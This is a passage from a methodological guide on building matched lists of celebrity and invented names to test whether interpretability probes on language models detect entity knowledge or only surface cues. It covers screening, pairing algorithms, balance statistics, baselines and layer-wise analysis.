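This strict rule is necessary because models often write plausible biographies of people they don't know. About a third of the answers that weren't refusals (43,831 of 128,349) contained no fact that the judge would credit. Each answer's similarity to the reference text did not separate the two groups well, averaging 0.88 for recognised entities and 0.80 for the rest. Counting every answer as a sign of knowledge would be misleading, because in Jung and Gonen's results Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.3% of questions about non-existent items as if they were real,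 and Gemma 3 12B did so for 73.3%.

Li and Shi included 45 fictional entities, most of them people, to measure how often their method gave false positives. They checked that web searches for these names returned nothing, and wrote a description and reference text for each, as they did for the real entities. The average score was 0.01 for people and software, and between 0.00 and 0.02 for each group of people. Fictional papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about.

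The low scores partly follow from the rule, since no answer about a fictional person can contain a true fact. They show that the judge rarely accepts invented facts, but they don't measure how often the models invented biographies. The tested names also had no web hits. An ordinary invented name might score higher if a model recalled a real person with the same name.

A researcher who adapts this method has no reference text for an invented person, so the procedure has to change:

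1. Ask the tested model what it knows about the name, with no description, in at least two wordings.
2. Check any specific claims against the people found in the other searches, and search for the claims themselves.
3. For each real bearer already found, ask again with a short description, such as "Wilson Brown, who was an American naval officer".
4. Count a hit only if the model states a true fact that neither the name nor the description gives away.

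Li and Shi's judge rejected facts about other people with the same name. Screening should count those facts as recognition. If a model asked about Wilson Brown describes the admiral's career, it knows of a real person with that name, regardless of whom the researcher had in mind.

The prompt's wording and the choice of judge matter mainly for borderline names. When Li and Shi compared four versions of their prompt, any two agreed in 90% to 91% of cases. When they compared three judges on the same sample of answers, Gemini and Claude credited 57% and 58% of them, while GPT-5.1 credited 42%. When judges disagree about an answer, it is safer to leave the name out.

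Li and Shi found that asking a model whether it knows a name, though simpler, is an incomplete test. They showed three leading models 3,350 pairs of entities and asked which one each model knew more about. Each model's ranking correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with how many of the 36 models recognised an entity. Among entities the model demonstrably knew, the ranking was almost unrelated to how well its own answers had scored. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected general fame instead of each model's own knowledge.

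That conclusion may be too strong, because the scores for the models' own answers also depended on how detailed the reference texts were. Two other results are more useful for screening. In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and a real one that the model knew, the models chose the fictional one only once. But when they knew one of two real entities and not the other, they answered that they recognised neither in 14% to 23% of cases. So when a model, at least a leading one, claims to know a name, that is strong evidence that it does, but a denial is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. This is a problem for screening a control set, because the main purpose is to find the names that the model does know, and it may deny knowing some of them.

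Screening names with an open-ended question has a similar limitation. The model may recognise a name without recalling anything about the person, as may have happened with Karpathy. Such a name would pass the screen, although a probe might correctly detect that it was familiar.

### What to do with a hit

The right response depends on what the model knows about the person:

- **Drop the name** if the model states a true fact about a bearer or knows the name from fiction. Also drop it if the evidence is unclear, for example when the name has thousands of matches in the corpus and the model's claims are hard to verify.
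- **Keep it as obscure** if a real person has the name but the model shows no sign of knowing them. Record the hit and report the probe's results with and without these names.
- **Relabel it as known** only if the known class includes people at several levels of fame. Otherwise the known class will contain a few minor figures who were never matched to anyone.

Li and Shi tested 36 models on the publicly listed names of all 103 medallists from a 2009 Chinese programming contest. Forty-six of the names, including those of 28 of the 49 bronze medallists, went unrecognised by every model. A strict web screen would reject all 46, but they are worth keeping because "unknown" is the right label for them, as far as the test can show.

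A few errors in the unknown class do little harm. Suppose a probe reads knowledge perfectly, but the model knows a share $m$ of the people in the invented list. The probe can't rank those names below the celebrities, so each comparison with one of them is a tie, and the AUC is

$$1 - \tfrac{m}{2}.$$

If the model knows 4 of 200 supposedly invented people, the AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.99.

Invented names that belong to real people also raise privacy concerns. A researcher who publishes a model's made-up biographies for invented names may be publishing false statements about private individuals who share those names. It is safer to publish the names and scores without the biographies.

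### How screening can bring the surface cue back

Deleting every name with a web hit can do more damage than the collisions themselves, even though it seems the most cautious policy. Ordinary names are the most likely to belong to real people, so the names that remain tend to be strange.

The figures for American names show how large the effect could be. Suppose that in both lists, every given name belongs to 1 person in 1,000, while 80% of the surnames belong to 1 person in 100,000 and the other 20% to 1 in a million. A probe can't yet use surname rarity to tell the lists apart, because it is the same in both. If the researcher then deletes every invented name that belongs to a living American, 3.7% of the invented names with the more common surnames remain, compared with 72% of those with the rarer ones.

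| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities with the more common surnames | 80% | 80% |
| Invented people with the more common surnames | 80% | 17% |
| AUC from surname rarity alone | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The researcher would need about 1,150 candidates to end up with 200 names, and a probe that did not measure recognition at all could then reach an AUC of 0.81. If the model recognised 1 person in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, 200 unscreened names would have only about a 5% chance of including someone it recognised.

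Deleting names that match real people can also disturb the balance of gender and origin. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the ten most common male names cover 16% of American men, while the ten most common female names cover slightly under 8% of women. The ten most common Hispanic surnames cover 14.2% of Hispanic Americans, while the ten most common surnames among White Americans cover 4.4% of that group. Invented men's names and Hispanic names are therefore more likely to match real people, and a strict screen would probably remove more of them.

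Some published methods deliberately use names that look invented. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning from a given text, replaces real entities with fictional ones so that models can't rely on memory. Its instructions for generating names exclude any found on Wikipedia or in a web search. They also ban ordinary first names and surnames, even in combination with made-up ones, and require names that are plausible but clearly invented. *StressEval* (2026), another test of reasoning, includes a novelist called Odran Mavek and a heroine called Vellum Quire. Such names suit tests that need to rule out memory, but their invented look would give a recognition probe an easy way to tell them from names like George Clooney and Taylor Swift.

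Requiring zero matches in a large corpus favours unusual name pairings, as it can with a web search, because almost any natural pairing of a common given name and a common surname is likely to occur somewhere in 2.6 trillion tokens. *PhantomBench* shows that a name with no matches isn't necessarily natural. Two human raters found its invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but significantly less specific, and some of the published examples, such as "Ava Tropical depression", are awkward.

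It is better to delete a name only if there is evidence that the model knows a bearer. Encyclopedia, corpus and web searches can find people to ask the model about, but a hit alone is not enough to remove a name. The researcher should replace each deleted name with one that has the same origin, gender pattern and token counts and a similarly common surname, then rebalance the two lists. It also helps to record how common the surnames were before and after screening. If the median invented surname had 3,000 bearers before and 300 after, the screen has removed ordinary names, and the researcher should relax it before training a probe.

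## Pairing the two lists and testing whether they can still be told apart

From the invented names that pass screening, the researcher must choose a set that makes the two lists match on all the cues at once. The researcher must then check that a classifier can't separate the lists without using the model's knowledge.

### The pairing algorithm

Medical statisticians solved a similar problem long ago, when they needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones who resembled them. Their method carries over to names with few changes:

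1. Generate at least 50 candidates for each celebrity, preferably by recombining real name parts.
2. Screen the candidates and remove any name that the tested model knows.
3. Keep only candidates that agree exactly with the celebrity on the token count of each part, the origin of each part and the gender band of the given name (for example, under 5% female).
4. Measure how far each remaining candidate lies from the celebrity on the continuous cues, such as token frequency, phonotactic score and how common the surname is.
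5. Choose one candidate per celebrity, never using a candidate twice, so that the total distance is as small as possible.
6. Check the balance of the finished lists, and drop any celebrity who has no acceptable candidate.

Steps 2 and 3 give the same result in either order, but running the exact filter first saves a lot of searching. Both must come before step 4, because screening mostly removes ordinary names, and a distance that includes surname frequency can then select the ordinary names that remain. It is better to measure surname frequency by counting bearers in a census than occurrences in text, because a celebrity's fame inflates the text count, and matching on it would be overmatching.

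Combining exact and approximate matching is a standard compromise, because exact agreement on every variable soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. *Assessing the effects of maternal HIV infection on pregnancy outcomes*, a study of mothers in Malawi, matches exactly on a few variables and takes the nearest neighbours on the rest.

A common choice for step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the cue values of a celebrity and a candidate, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the cues, then

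$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{(x_a - x_b)^{\top} S^{-1} (x_a - x_b)} .$$

With uncorrelated cues, this is just the ordinary distance measured in standard deviations. With correlated cues, it avoids counting the same difference twice. For two cues with correlation $\rho$, on which the names differ by $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations, the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} .$$

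### From sixty candidates to one

The name George Clooney again needs a counterpart that fits his period, with an English given name and an Irish surname. Suppose George is one token, Clooney is two, and the researcher has generated 60 candidates. The token counts, cue values and distances in this example are illustrative.

Screening removes five candidates, including "Kevin Doyle", because the model describes an Irish footballer of that name. The token filter removes 41 more. One of these is the earlier suggestion, "Keith Mulvaney", whose surname takes three tokens. The filters for origin, gender and decade leave four names. ("Leslie Cooney" fails on gender.)

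The table gives each name's difference from Clooney in standard deviations. The two frequency cues correlate at 0.6, and the phonotactic score is independent of both.

| Candidate | Last-token frequency | Rarest-token frequency | Phonotactic score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Feeney | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.36 |
| Philip Tierney | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Dennis Mooney | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
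| Martin Keogh | −0.2 | −0.9 | −2.0 | 2.23 |

"Dennis Mooney" is farther from Clooney than "Philip Tierney" is, even though it doesn't differ more on any cue. Names with a more common last token usually have a more common rarest token too, so it is unusual for a name to be higher than Clooney on one of these cues and lower on the other.

"Alan Feeney" is the nearest candidate for George Clooney, but pairing them may leave another celebrity with a poor match. The simplest procedure, which *Effectiveness of rural internships for veterinary students to combat veterinary workforce shortages* describes step by step, pairs each treated unit (here, a celebrity) with its nearest control (an invented name), removes both from the pool and repeats. Suppose the next celebrity is Matt Dillon, whose name is 0.40 from Feeney and 1.90 from Tierney. Pairing Clooney with Feeney and Dillon with Tierney gives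 a total distance of 2.26, while swapping the two controls reduces it to 0.97. According to *So Many Choices*, a guide to such methods, later matching methods use optimisation to find the assignment with the smallest total distance. Standard software does this for a few hundred names in well under a second, and here it would pair Clooney with "Philip Tierney".

Pairs chosen for the smallest total distance can still include a few bad ones, so the researcher needs a limit on how much the two names in a pair can differ, known as a caliper. Medical studies usually set it on the propensity score, which for names would be the probability, estimated from the cues, that a name belongs to a celebrity. *Propensity score interval matching* reports two recommended limits, 0.25 and 0.20 standard deviations of that score. Because this score is the output of a name-only classifier, the caliper rejects exactly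 the pairs that such a classifier could separate. The final test then needs a different classifier with other features, because otherwise the lists will pass partly because the researcher selected them to pass.

If the invented names recombine the celebrities' own names, the assignment pairs each given name with a new surname. The researcher rules out the original surname and every pairing that failed the screen, and the algorithm finds the best remaining shuffle.

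### Measuring balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar x_C - \bar x_I}{\sqrt{(s_C^2 + s_I^2)/2}} .$$

Here $\bar x_C$ and $\bar x_I$ are the averages of a cue in the celebrity and invented lists, and $s_C$ and $s_I$ are its standard deviations. For a yes-or-no cue, the averages are the shares of people with the cue, $p_C$ and $p_I$, and each variance is $p(1-p)$. For instance, if 12% of the celebrities and 6% of the invented people have matching initials, the SMD is 0.21.

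*Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* treats an imbalance below 0.1 as negligible. This threshold is a convention, and *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* notes that other researchers use 0.25 and that there is no consensus. The stricter value is better for names because a probe can combine small differences. If a cue is normally distributed with the same spread in both lists, an SMD of $\delta$ corresponds to an AUC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The third column below assumes ten independent cues with the same SMD.

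| SMD of each cue | AUC from one cue | AUC from ten cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

A significance test is a poor substitute for the SMD. As *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains, the SMD doesn't depend on sample size, but a test result does. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be clearly significant with 200 names per list and not significant with 42, although a probe could exploit it equally well in both cases. A researcher could therefore make a significant imbalance non-significant by discarding half the names, without improving the match.

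Two lists can also have matching averages but different spreads. For example, the invented surnames might all have six or seven letters, while the celebrities' surnames have between three and fourteen. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments* therefore also requires the ratio of the two variances to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

If a name is removed from one list, its partner should be removed from the other. *NAMESAKES* dropped both names in a pair when face detection failed on a picture for either one, which left between 996 and 1,186 of its 1,269 pairs, depending on the image model.

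### Splitting by name part

Balanced lists can still produce a misleading score if the training and test data overlap. Holding out full names isn't enough, because the same surname may appear in both sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Linear probes were trained on a model's activations to predict the result of comparing two numbers, and no pair of numbers appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe on the untrained model still scored 0.86 to 0.89. The individual numbers appeared in both sets, so the probe could apparently learn a value for each number from its token without the model comparing anything.

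If Michael Jackson is in the training data and Janet Jackson is in the test data, a probe can classify Janet correctly by learning that "Jackson" means a celebrity. Invented names that recombine parts of real ones can cause the opposite error. For example, a probe that has learned to associate "Jordan" with celebrities may classify the invented name Emily Jordan as real. The probe or baseline may then score well below 0.5, which indicates a bad split rather than perfectly matched lists.

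Three rules prevent most of this:

- A celebrity and the matching invented name stay on the same side of the split.
- No surname in the test data appears in the training data.
- No given name does either.

The third rule is the hardest to follow, because common given names link much of the list together. The simplest solution is to choose the test pairs first and then delete every training pair that shares a name part with them. Recombination makes the problem worse if the researcher shuffles all the surnames at once, so it is easier to swap surnames between two celebrities at a time. Michael Jordan and Taylor Swift, together with "Michael Swift" and "Taylor Jordan", then form a closed block of four names that can be placed together in either the training or the test data.

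The layer should also be chosen using the training data. In one analysis, Brzezinka chose the best layer on half of the athletes and measured the AUC on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The average AUCs for famous against fabricated athletes were 0.977 to 0.993, compared with 0.990 to 1.000 when the same names were used both to choose the layer and to measure the AUC. The drop was small because the probes were close to perfect at many layers, and a weaker probe's AUC could drop more.

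### The name-only baseline

The first test of the finished set is whether a classifier trained on the names alone can separate real names from invented ones. Reasonable inputs are all sequences of one to four letters, with markers for the start and end of each name part, plus token counts, token frequencies and length. The classifier should use the same splits as the probe. Logistic regression is a good default, but a set of decision trees, or another classifier that can combine features, may find mismatched pairs that logistic regression misses.

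More than one baseline is worth running. *Structured but Silent* used word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings from a separate language model. On the capability that each misleading request targeted, the probe was right 79% of the time and the sequence and embedding classifiers about 62%, so the embeddings gained almost nothing over word sequences there. With celebrities, an embedding model could do better for the wrong reason, since its embeddings may encode who they are.

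A high baseline AUC proves that the lists differ visibly, but a low one rules out only the cues that the classifier could learn from a few hundred names. A letter sequence such as "czyk" may be too rare in those names for the baseline to learn, yet it appears thousands of times in the tested model's training data, and the model may represent it in a form that a probe can use directly.

Small samples also make a low score hard to interpret. With 200 names per list, an AUC of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. With 42, the interval is 0.38 to 0.62. For Brzezinka's famous and fabricated athletes, the token-count AUC of 0.612 had an interval of 0.491 to 0.728 in the 7B model, so the lists could be perfectly matched or seriously mismatched. A sensible requirement is that the upper end of the interval be below 0.60. With 200 pairs, a baseline AUC of up to 0.54 can meet this requirement,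 but with 42 pairs even an AUC of 0.50 can't.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses probes to predict which steps in a model's reasoning matter. Besides comparing the probes with a regression on all the surface features, it correlates their predictions with each feature separately and finds consistently low correlations. Researchers testing a name probe should calculate the same correlations within each list. If short names get higher probe scores than long ones among both celebrity and invented names, the probe is probably detecting length.

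### The same probe on a random model

A second test replaces the tested model with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights. This copy knows nobody, so any success must come from the tokens, their number and their order. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparently meaningful activity in a dead fish. The researcher runs the whole procedure on $B$ random copies and calculates

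$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \text{AUC}_b \ge \text{AUC}_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $\text{AUC}_{\text{obs}}$ comes from the trained model and the numerator counts the random copies that do at least as well. With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The test requires no training of the language model, and a few hundred short prompts per copy take little time.

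The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In probes of BERT for the sentiment of film reviews, every layer clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than those in the random copies.

Randomising only the layers and keeping the trained input vectors is a different test, which shows how much the trained layers add to the information already in those vectors. In a test on Pythia 160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had added some geographical information, but much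 of what the probes used was already in the input vectors.

For a control set, the fully random copy detects differences in token count and repeated tokens well. It can't exclude cues that only a trained model computes, such as the mixed origins of "Keith Takahashi" or the unfamiliarity of the surname "Harsden". An AUC of 0.5 on the random copy is therefore necessary but far from sufficient.

### The same probe on the embedding layer

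The third test applies the probe to the input vectors, before the model has combined information from different tokens. Galeone and colleagues' real and invented entities would have failed this test, because their input vectors differed in length. The last token's input vector contains no information about the given name, so the test should also apply the probe to the sum of the vectors for all of the name's tokens.

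Recombined names pass this test automatically. A linear probe on summed vectors scores each name by adding the given name's contribution to the surname's. If Michael Jordan scores higher than "Michael Swift", Jordan contributes more than Swift, so Taylor Swift must score lower than "Taylor Jordan". The two comparisons that differ only in the given name cancel in the same way. Ties aside, the celebrities' names score higher in exactly two of the block's four comparisons whatever the probe's weights, which gives an AUC of 0.5. If a later layer separates these names, the model must have combined the two parts in some way. It may have recognised the person, or only a familiar pairing of words.

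With any other set, a high score at the embedding layer suggests a surface cue but doesn't prove one, because training also shapes the input vectors, as the place names showed. For example, the vector for a rare surname that one celebrity made famous may already contain information about that person. A low score rules out only cues that a linear probe can read from individual tokens.

### Reporting the gain

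The report of a probe's result should give both AUCs, their difference and an interval for the difference, calculated with a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws 200 pairs at random from the 200 test pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculates both AUCs and their difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If names share parts, the researcher should draw whole blocks instead of individual pairs.

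Suppose the probe reaches an AUC of 0.93 and the name-only baseline reaches 0.56. The intervals below use a standard approximation that treats the two AUCs as independent, so a bootstrap would give slightly different figures.

| Pairs | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, because an AUC near 0.5 varies more from sample to sample than one near 1. The interval doesn't account for the choice of layer or the random training split, so repeating the analysis with several splits is worthwhile. The gain is evidence that the activations contain information the baseline lacks, but as with Seo and colleagues' comparison, its size doesn't measure how much knowledge the probe detects.

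### What accuracy by layer should look like

If invented names differ from celebrity names only in what the model has learned about them, a probe should tell the two lists apart better after the layers where the model recognises people. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) investigated where this recognition happens by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays.

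One of their hypotheses, called hash and lookup, divides the work into two stages. The first layers combine the tokens of any name into a vector nearly unrelated to the vector of any other name, even one with the same surname. These layers treat "Michael Jordan" and an unknown name alike. Later layers hold the facts and respond only to the combinations they have stored. If this were strictly true, a probe's score on new names would stay at 0.5 through the first stage and then jump.

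In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team reports evidence against the strict hypothesis that early layers only combine tokens. The accuracy of a probe for the athlete's sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although it increased markedly between layers 4 and 5. The team also compared known athletes' names with unknown names made by recombining the same single-token given names and surnames. The known names produced larger MLP outputs as early as layer 1, which contradicts the idea that the first stage ignores what the model knows. The results fit another prediction better, that the MLP outputs for a full name would not be a simple sum of contributions from its two parts. The outputs were about 60% to 70% of the way to having no such additive structure. The researchers think a weaker version of the hypothesis may be right, in which early layers mostly combine tokens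 but already contain some information about the person.

Later work also finds recognition in early layers. When Yona and colleagues located one neuron for each of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. For 131 of the 200, reversing the neuron's activity damaged recall of that entity without disrupting the model generally. *Localising recognition* describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that responds to familiar two-token phrases such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", but also mistakenly responds to "Pope Anna". A related post, *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, reports that, at least in the first layer, a famous surname often makes about five different given names look familiar when combined with it. This is another reason to avoid sharing surnames across data splits.

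In Brzezinka's four models, probes read at the end of the question improved sharply between 15% and 30% of the way through the layers and then stayed near their maximum.

On a well-matched set, the AUC should be close to 0.5 at the embedding layer, rise steeply over roughly the first third of the model and then level off. A high AUC at the embedding layer points to a mismatch between the lists or to knowledge stored in single tokens. A high AUC at layer 3 is ambiguous, because both recognition and the response to familiar words that Kaplan and colleagues found can begin that early. Recombined names reduce the ambiguity, since both lists contain the same surnames.

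### Do published name sets match on all four cues?

No published set of known and invented person names appears to match on token count, phonotactics, origin and gender together. The closest ones each cover part of the list:

| Set | Token count | Phonotactics | Origin | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka's writers and musicians | Close under both tokenizers | Well-formed Polish names, but no scores | Polish names in both lists, but no reported test | No reported match |
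| *NAMESAKES* | Not matched | Similar spelling through small edits | Not matched | Not matched |
| Google DeepMind's athletes | Exact, one token per part | Same parts, but not equally often | Not matched | Not matched |
| Nayeem and Rafiei's first names | Different on purpose | Length only | Matched | Matched |

Google DeepMind's unknown names come from combining every given name with every surname. Michael therefore appears only as often as a rarer given name, while among the known athletes it may be much more common. A probe could use that difference to tell the lists apart. Swapping the athletes' surnames one-to-one would remove it. Nayeem and Rafiei's pairs are the best matched demographically, but they are first names only and don't contrast known people with unknown ones.

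None of these researchers tried to match all four cues, so the gap doesn't mean the task is impossible. A researcher could start from the Google DeepMind approach, swap surnames within groups of the same origin and token count, and publish the pairs with their SMDs and the baseline's AUC.

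## Testing whether a probe that passes the matching checks reads knowledge

Suppose a probe separates celebrities' names from invented names that match them on every surface cue. The probe may be reading recallable knowledge, which is the facts about a person that the model can produce when given the name. It may instead be reading familiarity, which is the trace that repeated exposure to a name leaves in the model. The model has both for a celebrity such as Michael Jordan and neither for an invented name, so matching surface cues can't show which one the probe reads.

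In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes on Pythia models to tell real people, companies and products from synthetic substitutes with similar backgrounds. In samples from each kind of relation, the median number of occurrences in Pythia's training text ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and was at most two for synthetic names. Probes on models with more than two billion parameters exceeded an AUC of 0.90. The researchers describe the probes as detecting both whether the model has seen an entity and whether it knows about that entity, but their data can't separate the two.

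The model may invent an answer when a name is familiar but the model has few facts about the person, as in the Karpathy example. A probe that reads only familiarity would give no warning of this kind of hallucination.

### Comparing the score with what the model recalls

The easiest test uses several hundred real people, ranging from famous to obscure. The researcher asks the model about each person and checks whether the probe's score rises with the share of facts the model recalls.

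*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) describes a similar test with a probe called KEEN. They asked each model an average of 5.3 questions about each of 3,472 people, places and other entities. They trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations at the last token of the name, about three-quarters of the way through the model. On entities left out of training, the predictions correlated with the true shares at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views.

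That gap doesn't show that the probe reads more than familiarity, because page views measure what people look up rather than what was in the model's training data. A count of mentions in that data might have done much better. KEEN was also trained on the share of correct answers. The same test is harder for a probe trained only on celebrities and invented names, because its training included no graded labels.

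With an open training corpus, the researcher can hold the number of mentions fixed. If $s$ is the probe's score, $K$ the share of facts recalled and $N$ the logarithm of the number of mentions, the partial correlation is

$$r_{sK\cdot N} = \frac{r_{sK} - r_{sN}\,r_{KN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sN}^2)(1-r_{KN}^2)}} .$$

Suppose the score correlates with recall at 0.60, and recall correlates with mentions at 0.70. If the score correlates with mentions at 0.55, the partial correlation between score and recall, holding mentions fixed, is 0.36, which is good evidence that the probe reads something besides exposure. The partial correlation falls to 0.09 if the score correlates with mentions at 0.80. A regression can also hold token counts and other surface cues fixed.

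Holding the number of mentions fixed is reasonable when comparing real people, because equally frequent names can come with very different amounts of information. For example, a news photographer's name may appear under thousands of pictures without a single fact about the photographer. It would be overmatching in a comparison of celebrities with invented names. In a related finding, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that an entity's prominence strongly raised models' knowledge of names but only weakly raised their knowledge of dates, which fits the idea that each fact needs enough mentions of its own.

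The test needs several questions per person, preferably including an open one like Li and Shi's, because the choice of questions affects the result. Questions about dates alone are a poor choice. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

Errors in the mention count are a more serious problem than errors in the recall score, because a noisy count only partly controls for familiarity, and the remaining effect of familiarity looks like knowledge. *LMEnt* provides the cleanest counts, but its largest model has only a billion parameters, and the suite's best accuracy on PopQA, a standard set of factual questions, is 7.4%. Pythia and OLMo offer larger models, but researchers have to count mentions by matching strings.

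Nishida and colleagues found that when a question used an entity's usual name, the total mentions of the entity under all its names predicted accuracy, while the count for that name added little. Both counts are worth including, because the total is a closer measure of what the model had a chance to learn and the name's own count is a closer measure of familiarity with the string.

Brzezinka's results for athletes give some evidence that probes mainly read familiarity. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of famous athletes the model described correctly in all five answers rose from 0 to 19 of 42, while the probe's near-perfect AUC for separating famous from fabricated athletes hardly changed. The strict marking exaggerates the contrast, because a model got no credit if it correctly identified Robert Lewandowski but said he had won a title he never won. Under a more lenient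 standard, the number rose from 6 to 33.

Brzezinka also trained probes to separate the famous athletes whom a model described correctly from those it got wrong. In the eight combinations of model and marking standard with enough names in each group, the AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. Three of the eight were lower than the AUC of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The test used only 42 names, so it doesn't rule out a knowledge signal, but it shows that near-perfect separation of famous from fabricated names doesn't extend to this harder task.

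### Are invented names an unnatural unknown class?

One objection to using invented names is that the unfamiliar names in a deployed model's input usually belong to real people about whom the model has learned little. A probe trained on invented names may have learned to detect something other than that lack of knowledge.

The best evidence against this objection is that models seem to treat rare and non-existent things alike, but similar behaviour is weak evidence about activations. *PhantomBench* found that refusal rates for the two rose and fell together, and in *NAMESAKES* the faces that image generators produced barely differed between the least famous people and altered versions of their names. However, Brzezinka's models gave only two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and fabricated athletes, even though probes separated the famous from the fabricated almost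 perfectly.

Brzezinka also measures activations directly, by computing how widely activity spreads across the neurons of a layer. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and $p_i = a_i^2/\sum_j a_j^2$, the effective number of active neurons is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Four equally active neurons give 4, and a single active one gives 1. This measure is not trained to separate two lists, so it has much less freedom than a probe to pick up an incidental cue.

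The better of two such measures separated famous from obscure athletes with AUCs of 0.971 to 1.000, and obscure from fabricated ones with AUCs of 0.699 to 0.824. Shuffled labels gave about 0.70 to 0.72, so the measure did not distinguish obscure from fabricated names in the smallest model, but it did in the larger ones. The objection is therefore partly right, since invented names resemble those of obscure people but are not interchangeable with them.

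A simple remedy is to train the probe on celebrities and invented names, freeze it, and score obscure real people. If their scores are close to those of the invented names, using invented names has done little harm. If their scores fall between those of the invented names and the celebrities, the researcher can check whether the higher-scoring people are the ones the model recalls something about. Training a new probe to separate obscure people from invented names would test something different, since that probe could use any difference between the two lists.

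### Teaching invented names at random

A stronger test uses invented names for both the known and the unknown group. The researcher draws up one list of invented names, teaches the model a random subset, and then compares the probe's scores on the taught and untaught names. Because the choice is random, the two groups match in expectation on undetected collisions with real people's names and on length, spelling, origin and every other surface cue, including cues nobody has thought of.

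*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes a way to teach models facts about invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a unique name and randomly chosen details, such as a birth date, university and employer. They trained models from scratch on short biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Because the details are random, a model can't guess them from a name, whereas a real person's surname can suggest a birthplace.

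Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, added an exact baseline for ignorance. A model that knows how common each answer is, but nothing about individuals, has an average prediction loss equal to the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v).$$

With 200 equally likely birth cities, $H = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$. A loss below this means the model has learned something about particular people.

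Their models first learned how common the answers were, then stayed at that baseline for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. An easy preliminary test is to run the probe on a checkpoint saved during this plateau. By then the model has read the names repeatedly but can't recall the facts that go with them, so a probe that separates seen from unseen names is reading familiarity.

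*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) combines 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames to form full names. Few celebrities use middle names, and the lists still give 400,000 names without them.

The decisive version needs three groups:

| Group | What the model reads | Familiar name | Recallable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 50 differently worded texts that agree about the person | Yes | Yes |
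| Seen | 50 texts with the same wording, but with new random facts in each | Yes | No |
| Never seen | Nothing | No | No |

When the facts change from text to text, names in both groups still appear among the same kinds of words, but the model has nothing consistent to learn about the person. The contradictions might have their own effect, so it would be worth adding a group whose names appear only in attendance lists or photo credits.

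The test should use the probe trained on celebrities and matched invented names, with its weights frozen. A new probe trained on the taught names would show only that some direction separates the groups. The AUCs below are illustrative and assume normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| What the probe reads | Taught against never seen | Seen against never seen | Taught against seen |
|---|---|---|---|
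| Familiarity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Recallable knowledge | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both equally | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest a fourth group, made up of names that each have a single biography repeated in one fixed wording. Models trained on such biographies could reproduce them almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about people left out of the fine-tuning. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, they answered 96.6% correctly. A probe applied just after the name identified the employer only about 2% of the time with one biography per person, but almost every time with five. Names with a single repeated biography therefore have stored facts that the model can't recall from the name. If a recognition probe scores them as highly as the taught names, it isn't reading recallable knowledge.

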